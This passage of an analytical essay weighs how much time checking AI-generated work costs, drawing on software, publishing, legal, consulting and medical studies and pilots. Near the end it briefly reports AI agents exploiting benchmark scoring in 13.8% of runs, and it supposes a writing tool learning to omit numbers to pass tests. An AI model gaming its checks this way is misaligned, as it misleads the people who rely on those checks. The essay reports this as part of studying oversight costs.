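An experiment on single tasks can miss checks that happen later, when someone else reviews the work or prepares it for the public. Software development is a good field for studying these later checks because programmers leave records at each stage. They save a set of changes as a "commit", submit changes for review in a "pull request" and eventually publish a numbered version as a "release".

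Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied the work records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with developers from the same year would have been misleading, because many who appeared not to use AI were using it privately.

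The table shows activity after developers adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone. A value of 1 means no change.

| Stage | Activity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The fairer comparison is between a 140% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases, which leaves out agents that work alone. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that these agents can't publish a release by design, so the researchers calculated no effect on releases for them. The usual summary slightly exaggerates the gap because it includes these agents in its figure for commits, a 180% rise.

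The figures imply that each release contains about twice as many commits as before, so the number of releases may understate how much developers are improving their software. But Demirer and colleagues also found that total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of four app marketplaces, despite a broad rise in the number of new apps. Either many of the additional apps are poor or people need longer to find the good ones.

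Checking probably explains part of the gap between code and releases. Each commit has about six times as many lines as before, so reviewers have far more to read. *Beyond Code Generation* reports that a developer at Google who writes an average change spends about an hour of active work getting it through review. That hour may not shrink when AI writes the code faster. But people also have to test products, decide which features to include and prepare a launch, so not all of the gap between commits and releases is a verification tax.

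Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. For a single stage, with the two inputs given equal weight for simplicity, the formula is:

Output = (½A⁻³ + ½E⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the work AI helped produce and E is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and increasing A without limit raises output by no more than 26%. Doubling A and increasing E by 10% raises output by 32%. In this example, a communications department that already has plenty of drafts would gain more from a little extra reviewing time than from any number of additional drafts.

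The real model has several stages, and the equal weights are invented. Demirer and colleagues also warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, and that they can judge quality only indirectly. The general pattern should still apply to communications, because a press release also needs approval before publication.

Other evidence from software development shows smaller gains and much discarded code. *Beyond Code Generation* cites three randomized field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which AI increased completed tasks by 26%. It also describes a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents. Only 44% of the code the agents produced ended up in commits, and users corrected, interrupted or otherwise objected to the agents in 44% of turns. Developers probably had to look at much of the discarded code before rejecting it, and a count of finished tasks doesn't measure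 that checking time.

### DORA's early dip

DORA, Google's research group on software delivery, expects AI to make many organisations less productive before it makes them more so. Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls this a J-curve and gives three reasons for the early dip: people have to learn the tools, later stages such as testing have to adapt to more code, and developers have to review what the AI wrote (the "verification tax").

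The report includes a calculator with an example company of 500 technical staff, each costing $176,000 a year. A 15% drop in productivity for three months would cost this company $3.3 million. The 15% and the three months are sample inputs for readers to replace with their own, not measurements of the tax. The report describes the depth and length of the drop as unpredictable.

The verification tax also probably doesn't belong in a temporary dip, because people have to check each new piece of work even after they have learned to use a tool. The report does list the tax again among ongoing costs that the calculator doesn't model directly. If the 15% drop lasted all year, it would cost the example company $13.2 million, more than the $11.6 million of first-year value from AI projected by the calculator.

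*Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, provides DORA's most direct evidence on checking AI work. Researchers analysed 1,110 comments from the third quarter of 2025 in which Google software engineers described how AI had affected their work. For all ten uses of AI, from generating code to writing documentation, engineers mentioned both greater speed and the burden of checking. Baolin and Harvey conclude that the time saved in creating work is often spent checking it.

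That is very close to the Ragan and Page finding, and it also lacks figures for time saved or spent. The comments are more useful as evidence that the problem isn't limited to communicators or to people who know little about AI.

### Why the results differ

One reason is that the studies stop the clock at different points and leave different checks out:

| Study | Age of the tools | When the work counted as finished | Checks or repairs it could miss |
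|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Early 2023 | The writer submitted a text | Fact-checking |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | GPT-3 family | The agent resolved a customer's problem | Repeat contacts after a wrong answer |
| METR, both experiments | 2025 to early 2026 | The developer completed a task | Repairs after completion |
| Demirer and colleagues | 2022 to 2026 | The developer published a release | Repairs after publication |

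Thompson argues that companies have to measure the whole workflow, including the time people spend managing AI. He cites research by the economist Anders Humlum, which found that about half the time people spend using language models goes to work such as quality control and refining prompts. This figure is a share of the time spent using AI, so it isn't comparable with Workday's 37%, which is a share of the time saved.

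How much AI helps depends on the kind of task, even when the tools are similar. Google's report on returns cites an analysis of tens of thousands of engineers, in which AI raised productivity by 35% to 40% on simple new projects but often by 10% or less on complex old code. Changes to old code have to fit with a lot of existing work, much as a company statement has to fit with what the company has already told investors and staff. A new internal newsletter has less to be checked against.

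Experts can check AI's work faster than novices, but they also need less help, as the support agents and METR's first group of developers illustrate. Novices have more to gain from AI if they can easily see when it is wrong. In factual writing, novices may save the most time because they don't know what to check, in which case part of the saving is illusory. The OECD (2025) similarly concludes from experiments that gains depend on how well AI fits the task, on the user's expertise and on the user's ability to evaluate the output.

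Noy and Zhang's writers and METR's first developers probably got such different results largely because their work required different levels of accuracy. The writers could submit a plausible text, while the developers had to produce code that worked in projects with high standards. A press release needs some of the writers' fluency, but it also has to meet standards similar to the developers', so neither the 40% saving nor the 19% slowdown is a good forecast for it.

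Newer models clearly help, but the evidence is strongest for code. The developers in METR's original study went from a measured slowdown to a probable speedup in less than a year, though the exact change can't be known because participants were selective.

### What national productivity figures can show

If AI saves a lot of time across the economy, output per hour worked should eventually rise. Some economists think it already has. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas wrote that a large upward revision to the aggregate data showed signs of gains from AI. Fortune reported a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that productivity had grown a cumulative 1.9% more than expected since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It also cited a 2024 forecast, associated with the economist Daron Acemoglu, of only a 0.5% gain over ten years.

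CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns against basing budgets on productivity gains that may not last. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office added an AI productivity adjustment to its baseline forecast for the first time. If the recent productivity increase proves temporary, the error could add about $2.2 trillion to US federal borrowing over a decade.

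National productivity figures count time spent checking AI work as hours worked, but they can't be used to measure the size of the verification tax. Suppose AI saves 2% of all working hours before checking, and checks and repairs take up half of that. Output per hour then rises by about 1%, as it would if AI saved 1% and needed no checking. So if AI caused a rise in productivity, the rise is evidence that checking doesn't cancel all of AI's savings everywhere, but the verification tax could still be very large.

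These figures also can't settle the question for communicators, who account for a tiny part of the economy. National accounts mostly measure what companies sell, which rarely includes their own press releases. If a department used AI to write 50% more releases in the same hours, its company's measured productivity would not change unless the extra releases increased sales, regardless of how much time staff spent checking them.

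## What happens when checks are skipped or passed on

The easiest way to cut a verification tax is to stop checking. A communicator who glances at an AI draft and publishes it spends almost no time checking, so a survey or timed experiment would record a large net saving. But if a figure in the draft is wrong, dealing with the error takes time later, and often that time is someone else's.

An escaped error is a mistake in AI output that reaches its audience, either because the check missed it or because nobody checked. Including these errors adds a second term to the checking time:

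Full cost of a check = V + m × L

V is the same checking time as in the net-saving formula, m is the chance that a serious error escapes, and L is the time lost when one does.

### Ten minutes or forty

Suppose a company spends 40 hours calling journalists, issuing a corrected release and meeting with lawyers after a serious error in a press release. The table compares three checks, again with invented numbers.

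| | Quick check | Careful check | Very careful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking time (V) | 10 min | 40 min | 80 min |
| Chance of a serious escaped error (m) | 3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss (m × L) | 72 min | 12 min | 2 min |
| Full cost | 82 min | 52 min | 82 min |

The quick check takes half an hour less than the careful one, but adding the expected time lost to the errors it misses makes it half an hour longer overall. Checking can also go too far, since extending it from 40 minutes to 80 prevents less than ten minutes of expected loss.

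The earlier press release took 120 minutes to write by hand. With AI, it took 15 minutes to draft and an average of 18 to repair. AI saves 47 minutes with the careful check and appears to save 77 with the quick one. Subtracting the expected losses leaves 35 minutes for the careful check and 5 for the quick one. This slightly understates AI's advantage, because people also make serious mistakes when they write by hand. If the handwritten release also carries a 0.5% risk, both savings rise by 12 minutes.

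The quick check is better if an error would lose the office less than 20 hours, so a notice about the canteen's opening times doesn't need a 40-minute check. But a press office rarely knows m or L. A communicator who always does the quick check has a 54% chance of publishing 20 releases without a serious error. If that happens, she will probably conclude that ten minutes is enough.

L may also be growing. In his Project Syndicate essay, Frey points out that a chatbot's invented paragraph is annoying, but an AI agent that moves money or deletes a database can do real damage quickly.

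### The person who skips the check rarely pays for it

The communicator's colleagues lose most of the 40 hours. If she loses only four hours herself, the quick check takes about 17 minutes of her time in all, and the careful one takes 41. Skimming therefore makes sense for her, even though the company loses an extra half hour per release.

Fahn and Li think many organisations get too little checking because employers judge people on visible products such as documents and slides, while checking is slow and largely invisible. They attribute this to people responding rationally to how employers reward work, not to laziness.

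*AI Debt* (2026) compares unchecked AI work to borrowing. AI debt is the accumulated obligation to repair work that people produced with AI faster than they checked it. It has a principal, an interest rate and a debtor, but the burden often falls on someone else, such as a judge, a client or a colleague. In the earlier water statement, the debtor is a communicator who never checked the 30% figure, the principal is the time needed to correct it, and the interest falls on colleagues who reused it.

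This is close to the "verification debt" that Celik and Al-Hashimi describe in science, but Ragan and Page focus more on who bears the consequences. Unlike a lender, who agrees to a loan and knows its size, someone who receives an unchecked draft has agreed to nothing and may not know it needs repair. Ragan and Page's main recommendation is to measure AI's effects across a whole workflow, since one user's time savings can create work for someone else.

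### How much time workslop costs

In *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) coined the term "workslop" for AI-made work that only looks finished. They write that it "transfers the effort from creator to receiver" (quoted in Gizmodo).

The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. About 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and they reported spending nearly two hours on each instance. The researchers put the cost at $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These amounts are consistent only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% who receive workslop, since applying it to every employee would give about $22 million a year.

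Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, told AB Magazine that the nearly two hours are only about 20 minutes more than the recipient would have needed if the sender hadn't used AI. On that basis, AI accounts for about a sixth of the cost, or roughly $30 a month per recipient and $1.5 million a year for the company.

The communicator in the first example saved 70 minutes by getting a draft from AI. If she forwards it unchecked and one colleague loses an extra 20 minutes, the company is still 50 minutes ahead, but if four colleagues each lose 20 minutes, it is 10 minutes behind. The number of recipients matters a lot in communications, where several executives and a lawyer may read the same draft before publication.

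The survey has other weaknesses. Its cost estimate relies on respondents' own reports of their time and salaries (Fortune, 2025). Recipients also have to guess whether a colleague used AI, and some probably blame AI for bad memos written without it. The 20-minute difference depends on an even harder guess, about how long the same task would have taken if the sender hadn't used AI. BetterUp also presents workslop as a leadership problem and sells a product to solve it.

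A later survey had similar results. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, cite a figure of 38% for US desk workers who receive workslop, and 3.4 hours a month for the time spent dealing with it. That is about 47 minutes a week, less than the 75 minutes that Workday's "highly engaged" employees spend repairing other people's AI output. If only a sixth of that monthly time is extra, these recipients lose about half an hour a month to AI.

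### Lost trust makes later checks longer

Choudhuri and colleagues also ran their own survey of 1,534 knowledge workers at Microsoft. They asked what counts as good or bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches you. Of those who answered, 63.6% wrote that the sender should read and verify the work before passing it on, and 18.9% complained that senders save time by leaving the checking, cutting or redoing to the reader. Because the question was open-ended, the share who have experienced this problem could be much higher than the share who thought to mention it.

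A few respondents objected to receiving AI drafts labeled as needing verification. One described this as "subcontracting the work to ME". Labeling an unchecked draft is better than sending a polished one with no label, because the reader knows to check it. But the label doesn't reduce the total amount of checking, and the reader often knows less than the sender about where the claims came from.

A careless draft can also affect how recipients treat the sender's later work. When senders didn't explain how they had handled AI output, some recipients checked the text for signs of human review, such as whether stock phrases had been removed. One wrote that after receiving slop they would be on guard with any future work from that person. In the earlier sum, one careless draft raises V for every later draft from the same sender, including those she checked properly. The Next Web (2026) reports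 that a third of people in one survey were less likely to want to work with the sender again.

The Next Web also describes "knowledge decay", a slower process in which errors and low-effort AI work accumulate in an organisation over months. In a communications department, the obvious risk is the archive, because staff reuse old statements. If nobody catches a wrong founding date in a March statement, someone may use that statement as the "approved source" when checking a draft in October.

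### More papers than arXiv's moderators could handle

Even when everyone does their job, checkers can fall behind because more work arrives than they have time for. This happened at arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that researchers share before peer review), where volunteer moderators check whether submissions meet its standards.

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced that from 1 October arXiv would limit each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

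AI isn't the only possible reason for the growth, since submissions also doubled between 2016 and 2024, mostly before ChatGPT existed, though that took eight years and the latest doubling took only two. arXiv also told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Good papers could wait days or weeks because of other people's unchecked work.

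arXiv had already tried to make careless authors bear more of the cost. In July, CERN Courier (2026) reported that anyone who submits a paper with unchecked AI output risks a year's suspension. The evidence has to be incontrovertible, such as a reference to a nonexistent paper or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. This raises the author's own share of L, but only for mistakes that a moderator can prove. An author whose AI misread a result has little to fear from the rule.

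Submissions to arXiv kept growing despite the limit, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%, compared with an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The limit may have slowed the growth a little, but one month is too short to tell.

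Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the amount of science entering the record to the time volunteers have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. The objection has some force, because a limit per person restricts a productive laboratory as much as someone sending in junk. But moderators' time was already limiting what got through promptly, and without a cap, the shortage of their time delays everyone.

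### A model of checking capacity

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, describes this shortage with a short formula. In slightly simplified notation:

Share of work checked = a + (1 − a) × C / W

Here a is the share of checking that software can do, C is the amount of checking people have time for, and W is the amount they would need to do to check everything. If C is larger than W, the share checked is 100%.

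In Gan's example, software checks a fifth of the work and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% is checked (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). If AI doubles the amount of work and the number of checkers stays the same, people can check only a quarter of the rest, and the total share checked falls to 40%.

The number of unchecked texts grows faster than the percentage left unchecked. A department that produces 100 texts a month and checks 60% of them leaves 40 unchecked. If it produces 200 and checks 40%, it leaves 120 unchecked, three times as many. To check 60% again, it would have to double its checking staff or raise the share that software can do from 20% to about 47%. This makes the earlier finding that half of communicators were using AI to produce more content more worrying, though most departments probably started with more spare checking time than Gan's example assumes.

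The formula describes capacity and leaves out how many errors the unchecked work contains. It also treats each piece of work as either checked or unchecked, while a busy editor is more likely to skim everything. Gan's data from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, fit skimming better. The number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, but since 2022 reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident. This evidence is only suggestive, because the field has boomed and the conference may have had to recruit less experienced reviewers.

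Gan adds a delayed effect to the model. If people learn to judge work by doing it, automating junior tasks reduces the supply of experienced checkers, but only once the missing juniors would have become senior. Frey and others share this worry, and Gan's model specifies when the supply would fall. Having enough checkers today therefore doesn't mean there will be enough later. Gan says the prediction is still untested.

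### Two errors that reached their audience

The Sullivan & Cromwell motion that Frey cites shows how many people one missed error can create work for. The firm filed the motion on 9 April 2026, in a case involving Prince Global Holdings. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion even misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, and that opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner raised the errors.

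Nine days after the filing, the co-founder of the firm's bankruptcy group apologised in a letter to the judge and attached a list of the mistakes. According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026), the firm also rechecked all its filings in the matter and found no other errors that it attributed to AI. L therefore included the time of a senior partner, the people who repeated the review, the opposing lawyers and the judge. Only some of that time would appear in the firm's own records, and probably none of it in a measurement of how long the motion took to write.

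Fahn and Li describe the best-known case in consulting, a Deloitte Australia report that cited nonexistent sources. The report cost $289,000, according to eWeek's *AI Tools Flood Workplaces With ‘Workslop,’ Hurting Productivity and Team Trust* (2025). Even a refund of a tenth of that would have paid for 289 hours of checking at $100 an hour, more than an hour for each of the report's 237 pages. Fahn and Li add that the mistakes caused repair work, friction over the contract and a loss of trust, even if the report's broad conclusions were defensible.

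These cases are known only because somebody caught the errors, so they can't show how often errors get through. Both involved invented or misquoted sources, which an outsider can detect by looking them up. A press release that subtly exaggerates a result may never be caught, although it misleads just as many readers.

### How often people use AI output unchecked

Good figures on unchecked AI use are scarce, partly because surveys have to ask people to admit to carelessness. In BetterUp's data, 53% admit to sending workslop. This isn't quite a rate of unchecked use, because it includes people who checked a draft and sent it anyway, and excludes those who checked nothing and had no problems. It also doesn't give the share of AI drafts that people leave unchecked, which a manager would need in order to estimate m.

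In Noy and Zhang's experiment, a third of the writers said they submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited. They had little reason to check facts, so that share is probably too high for a company's public statements, though it may be about right for internal messages that nobody expects to matter. Communicators describe themselves as more careful. Nearly all the AI users in Muck Rack's survey said they always or often edit AI text, but editing for style can leave a wrong number unchanged.

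Invented references in published papers provide evidence of skipped checks without relying on people to admit to them. According to ChatAI's summary of a study in The Lancet, researchers at Columbia University searched 2.5 million biomedical papers for such references. They found them in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. AI models generally improved over those years, so the tenfold rise probably means many more authors were using AI references without looking them up.

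One in 277 is still a small share. The study cites earlier estimates that 30% to 69% of the biomedical references that AI models generate are fabricated. Even at the lower rate, a list of ten unchecked references would contain at least one fake 97% of the time, if the errors were independent. So either few authors copy whole reference lists from AI without checking, or the tools they use now fabricate references at a much lower rate than those estimates. We can infer little from either explanation about unchecked claims in the text of a paper, where a mistake doesn't leave a reference that anyone can look up.

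## What shortens the checking

Software can look up every reference in a paper within seconds, so invented references are among the quickest AI errors to catch. Most claims in a press release aren't in any database, so the person checking them has to save time in other ways, nearly all of which risk letting some errors through.

### Checking only the doubtful outputs

If an AI model could flag the answers it had probably got wrong, a person could check only those. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested this with four AI models on six kinds of financial document work, including copying details out of fund documents, reconciling balances with lists of transactions, and summarising real company filings.

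Ahuja set up each model in three ways. The plain version did the task. The second version also had to quote a source passage for each answer, state its confidence, and decline to answer if the document gave no support. The third version did all of this, then reread its work against the source and corrected it.

Ahuja calculated what share of the answers a reviewer would have to check, starting with the least confident, to leave no more than 1% of all answers wrong. No person reviewed the answers. Ahuja chose the confidence cut-off using half of the cases and applied it to the other half, much as a company might set one from a pilot.

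| | Plain | Sources and confidence | Sources, confidence and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Quoted passages that exist in the document | 90.4% | 93.3% | 95.2% |
| Review rate | 100% | 49% | 44% |
| Error limit held | 20 of 20 cases | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Response time | 9.7 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 22.1 seconds |

In the earlier example of a background paper with 60 statements, a review rate of 49% would cut checking from four hours to about two, and the verification tax from 49% to 28%. But the 1% limit is loose for published text. An office that only just met it would publish about six wrong statements in every ten such papers.

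Ahuja reports whether errors stayed under the limit, but not how many got through. According to the paper, only the self-check version breaks the limit, but 16 cases out of 20 is hardly different from 17. A better reason to distrust that version's 44% review rate is that even someone who knew in advance where the errors were would have needed to review 47% of its answers, so the lower rate probably came partly from missing errors.

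The 100% for the plain version also makes confidence scores look more useful than they are. Ahuja assumes that a reviewer without them has to check everything, but the reviewer could skip answers at random and still meet the limit on average. The plain version made no mistakes when copying details, so she could skip all of those. It got about 17% of reconciliations wrong, so she would have to check 94% of them. Averaged over the six tasks, she would check roughly 49%, the same as with confidence scores. She would first need a trial sample to learn the error rate for each task, but Ahuja's method needs one too. Knowing which tasks a tool does well may reduce checking as much as a confidence score on every answer.

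Confidence scores were also close to useless on the task most like a communicator's work. A right statement from a summary of a filing scored higher than a wrong one only about 52% of the time, when a coin toss would give 50%. Across all tasks, the figure was 63%. I would therefore not expect a communicator to halve her checking by asking an AI model to rate its confidence.

### A second reader for the riskiest scans

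A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested a similar idea with real people doing the checking. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on almost 106,000 women. Half, chosen at random, had their scans read by two radiologists, as is standard. For the other half, AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

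Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who had no cancer. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), an earlier report on the same trial, reports 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without, a reduction of 44%. With only one reading per scan, the reduction would have been about 50%, so the trial came close to the largest reduction this design allowed.

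This is stronger evidence than Ahuja's because it includes a count of what the readers missed. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76, though the difference could be due to chance. A press office has no similar count of the errors its checkers miss.

The trial is weaker evidence about the verification tax because the radiologists were checking scans, not AI-generated work. AI removed a second reading that hospitals already did. The 44% refers to the number of readings, not the time spent on them, and a reading with AI may take more or less time than one without. Because the AI both sorted the scans and helped people read them, the trial can't show how much of the better detection came from the sorting.

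A communications department could copy the rule by having one person read every AI draft and a second person read only those on risky subjects, such as layoffs or financial results. Dropping the first reader too would be riskier. In *Performance across different versions*, the AI version from the Swedish trial gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. The other 13% would have gone unread if lower-scoring scans had needed no radiologist. A newer version raised that 87% to 93.5%, but both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings. Some of those cancers weren't yet visible at screening, but the result suggests that an update can improve the ranking without helping much with the cases people overlook.

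AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a partly autonomous approach that cut the workload further, by 62% to 66%. With ordinary digital mammography, it found more cancers but also raised the share of women called back for more tests, which would take up some of the time saved on reading.

### Fewer checks as a record builds up

A manager who reads everything a new employee writes will usually check less after a few months. Utah is trying the same approach with an AI that prescribes acne treatments. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which adults answer questions, scan their faces with a phone and can get a prescription without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, all applied to the skin.

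ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI prescribes directly and a physician does a daily review of the cases afterwards. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which follows the company's blog post, differs on several details. There, two physicians approve each of the first prescriptions, later reviews happen at least weekly, and the final sample is 10% of each month's prescriptions, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a clinician. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

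The agreement target is easy to meet, because Nolla already reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since doctors disagree with each other. An earlier Utah pilot uses an AI from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. Early state data showed that clinicians agreed with that AI as often as with one another.

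The requirement of no serious adverse events is stricter, but the small number of patients limits how much it can show. If one prescription in 200 is seriously wrong, the first 100 patients would include no such case about 61% of the time. After 600 patients, that chance falls to 5%, so the second stage is a much better test than the first. But if the rate is one in 2,000, the chance of seeing no serious error in 600 patients is still about three in four.

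Sampling is weaker still at catching individual mistakes. If 1,000 prescriptions contain five serious errors, a random 10% sample misses all five about 59% of the time. Reviewers also check the sample only after patients have received their prescriptions. Sampling is therefore a good way to notice that the AI has started making a common mistake, but it does little to stop rare ones. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but only with mistakes that cause a noticeable problem.

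Nolla still has some reason to keep checking. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's output, so it can't pass all the consequences of a skipped check on to its patients.

A good record may also not carry over to new cases. Google's breast-screening AI did well on 115,973 past mammograms. But when 12 sites tried it on new cases, it needed a new cut-off score because the cases differed from the old ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A communications department would face the same problem each time its supplier replaced the AI model.

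The Doctronic pilot deals with part of this by keeping a separate record for each class of drug. Physicians have to review the first 250 renewals in a class before the AI can act alone in it, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, a clinician still had to authorise every request. Reducing checks this way takes time and many similar cases.

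Communicators rarely have that many. A large company might publish 250 job advertisements in a few months, and could then reasonably check one in ten. With four earnings releases a year, it would need more than 60 years to build the same record.

### Source links and automatic tests

When every claim still needs a check, a quoted source passage can make each check faster. If the communicator can find the right passage in one minute instead of four, the 60 statements in her background paper take one hour to check, not four. (These times are invented, and Ahuja didn't time anyone using the quotations.)

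In Ahuja's second version, though, nearly 7% of the quoted passages did not occur in the document, which would be about four of the 60. Software can find these with a plain text search, as Ahuja's did. At first, a fifth of the passages it flagged were false alarms, missing only from a converted copy of the filing. A person who trusted the search would have wasted time on quotations that were fine.

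The communicator still has to read the passage, because even a real passage can fail to support the claim, as with the two figures for Indian sailors in the chatbot study by Suzgun and colleagues.

Ahuja also used software to test whether every number in a comparison of funds appeared in the right filing. A communications team could use a similar test to flag any figure in a draft that isn't in its approved documents. The test would catch an invented percentage in seconds. But it would pass the 30% cut in water use from the earlier example, because that number is in the company's records, and it would miss the sale of the mill.

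Software developers have more experience with such tests. *Beyond Code Generation* describes a Meta system in which AI writes tests for existing code and software filters them before an engineer looks. In one evaluation, 75% of the AI's tests could run, 57% passed reliably and only 25% covered code that existing tests had missed. If engineers see only those 25%, they have a quarter as many tests to review. In separate trials at Meta, engineers accepted 73% of the system's recommendations, so they still had some poor ones to reject after the filtering.

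Tests can also be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 programming tasks that a leading model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions for 59.4% of them. A person has to investigate a failed test even when the AI's work is correct. Tests can also pass faulty work. In a benchmark of long programming tasks, agents exploited the scoring in 13.8% of runs. A writing tool tested on its numbers might similarly learn to leave numbers out, and the communicator would have to notice what was missing.

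### A second AI model as checker

Using another AI model to check a draft takes seconds and could cover claims that simple tests can't. This may improve the paper even if the communicator still checks all 60 claims herself, but it saves her time only if she skips some of the claims the model approves.

Ahuja found no gain in accuracy from adding a self-check. Accuracy differed between the plain and self-checking versions in 15 cases, getting worse in 11 and better in four. The decline could be chance, and the self-checking version also had to provide sources and confidence scores, so the rereading may not be the cause. The self-check did slightly raise the share of quotations that were real, and it added only about ten seconds per response, which is little compared with an hour of a person's time.

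A different model might check work better than the model that produced it, but the two may share mistakes. *Beyond Code Generation* asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a code change and another approves it. That depends on how often both models make the same mistake, which neither that paper nor Ahuja measures.

Suppose 2% of the 60 statements are wrong and a second model catches 80% of those errors. If the communicator checks only what the model flags, about one paper in five still contains an error. If half of the errors come from outdated web pages that both models relied on, the second model misses all of those and catches 80% of the rest, and about half of the papers contain an error. In both cases, if the model also wrongly flags 5% of the correct statements, she has about four statements to check and finishes in a quarter of an hour, so she can't tell from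 the time saved which case she is in.

An 80% catch rate may also be too optimistic, because GPT-5.4 did poorly at finding errors in newspaper articles, though newer models may do better.

One of Ahuja's mistakes shows how agreement can mislead. An answer key misclassified a client who fell below every legal size threshold. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, while another made the same mistake as the key and got a perfect score. All of the automatic checks passed, and Ahuja found the error only by investigating a result that looked implausible.

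*Beyond Code Generation* recommends combining different kinds of evidence and matching the amount of review to the risk. For a press release, a reviewer could run a text search for each quotation, have a second model look for contradictions, and phone the person quoted. These checks are less likely to all miss the same error than three AI models reading the same draft, though the phone call takes longer than the other two checks combined.

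### Choosing tasks that are quick to check

Ahuja argues that AI is worth using even when a person reviews every answer, as long as checking an answer takes much less time than producing it. Copying details from a fund document meets this condition because a person can compare two numbers at a glance. In work that depends on judgment, checking takes nearly as long as deciding, so AI saves little time even if its answers are usually right.

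In communications, the quickest texts to check are often new versions of something the communicator has already approved. Suppose she needs five social media posts based on yesterday's press release. Writing them herself takes 40 minutes. AI drafts them in five, and she can check them in eight because she knows every fact in the release. She saves 27 minutes, and the verification tax is 23%. Five posts about the company's early history would take just as long to draft, but checking them in the archive might take her the rest of the morning.

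Other good candidates are a summary of a meeting she attended, a shorter version of an approved speech, and a list of press coverage with links. Asking AI for 20 headlines also works, because she only has to check the one she uses. A statement about a lawsuit and a profile of a market she doesn't know are poor candidates.

She can also make a slow task quicker to check by collecting the facts before she asks for a draft. For the water statement, she would list the approved facts from the meter readings and the old sustainability report, then tell the AI to use nothing else. She would probably notice the missing mill while making the list. Making the list takes time, which offsets part of the time she saves on checking.

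One drawback of choosing tasks this way is that some of the texts that are quickest to check are also quick to write. Using AI for the notice about holiday opening hours saved only six minutes. A team that used AI only for such notices could have a low verification tax and still save almost no time.

### Will better models remove the tax?

The strongest evidence that they might comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

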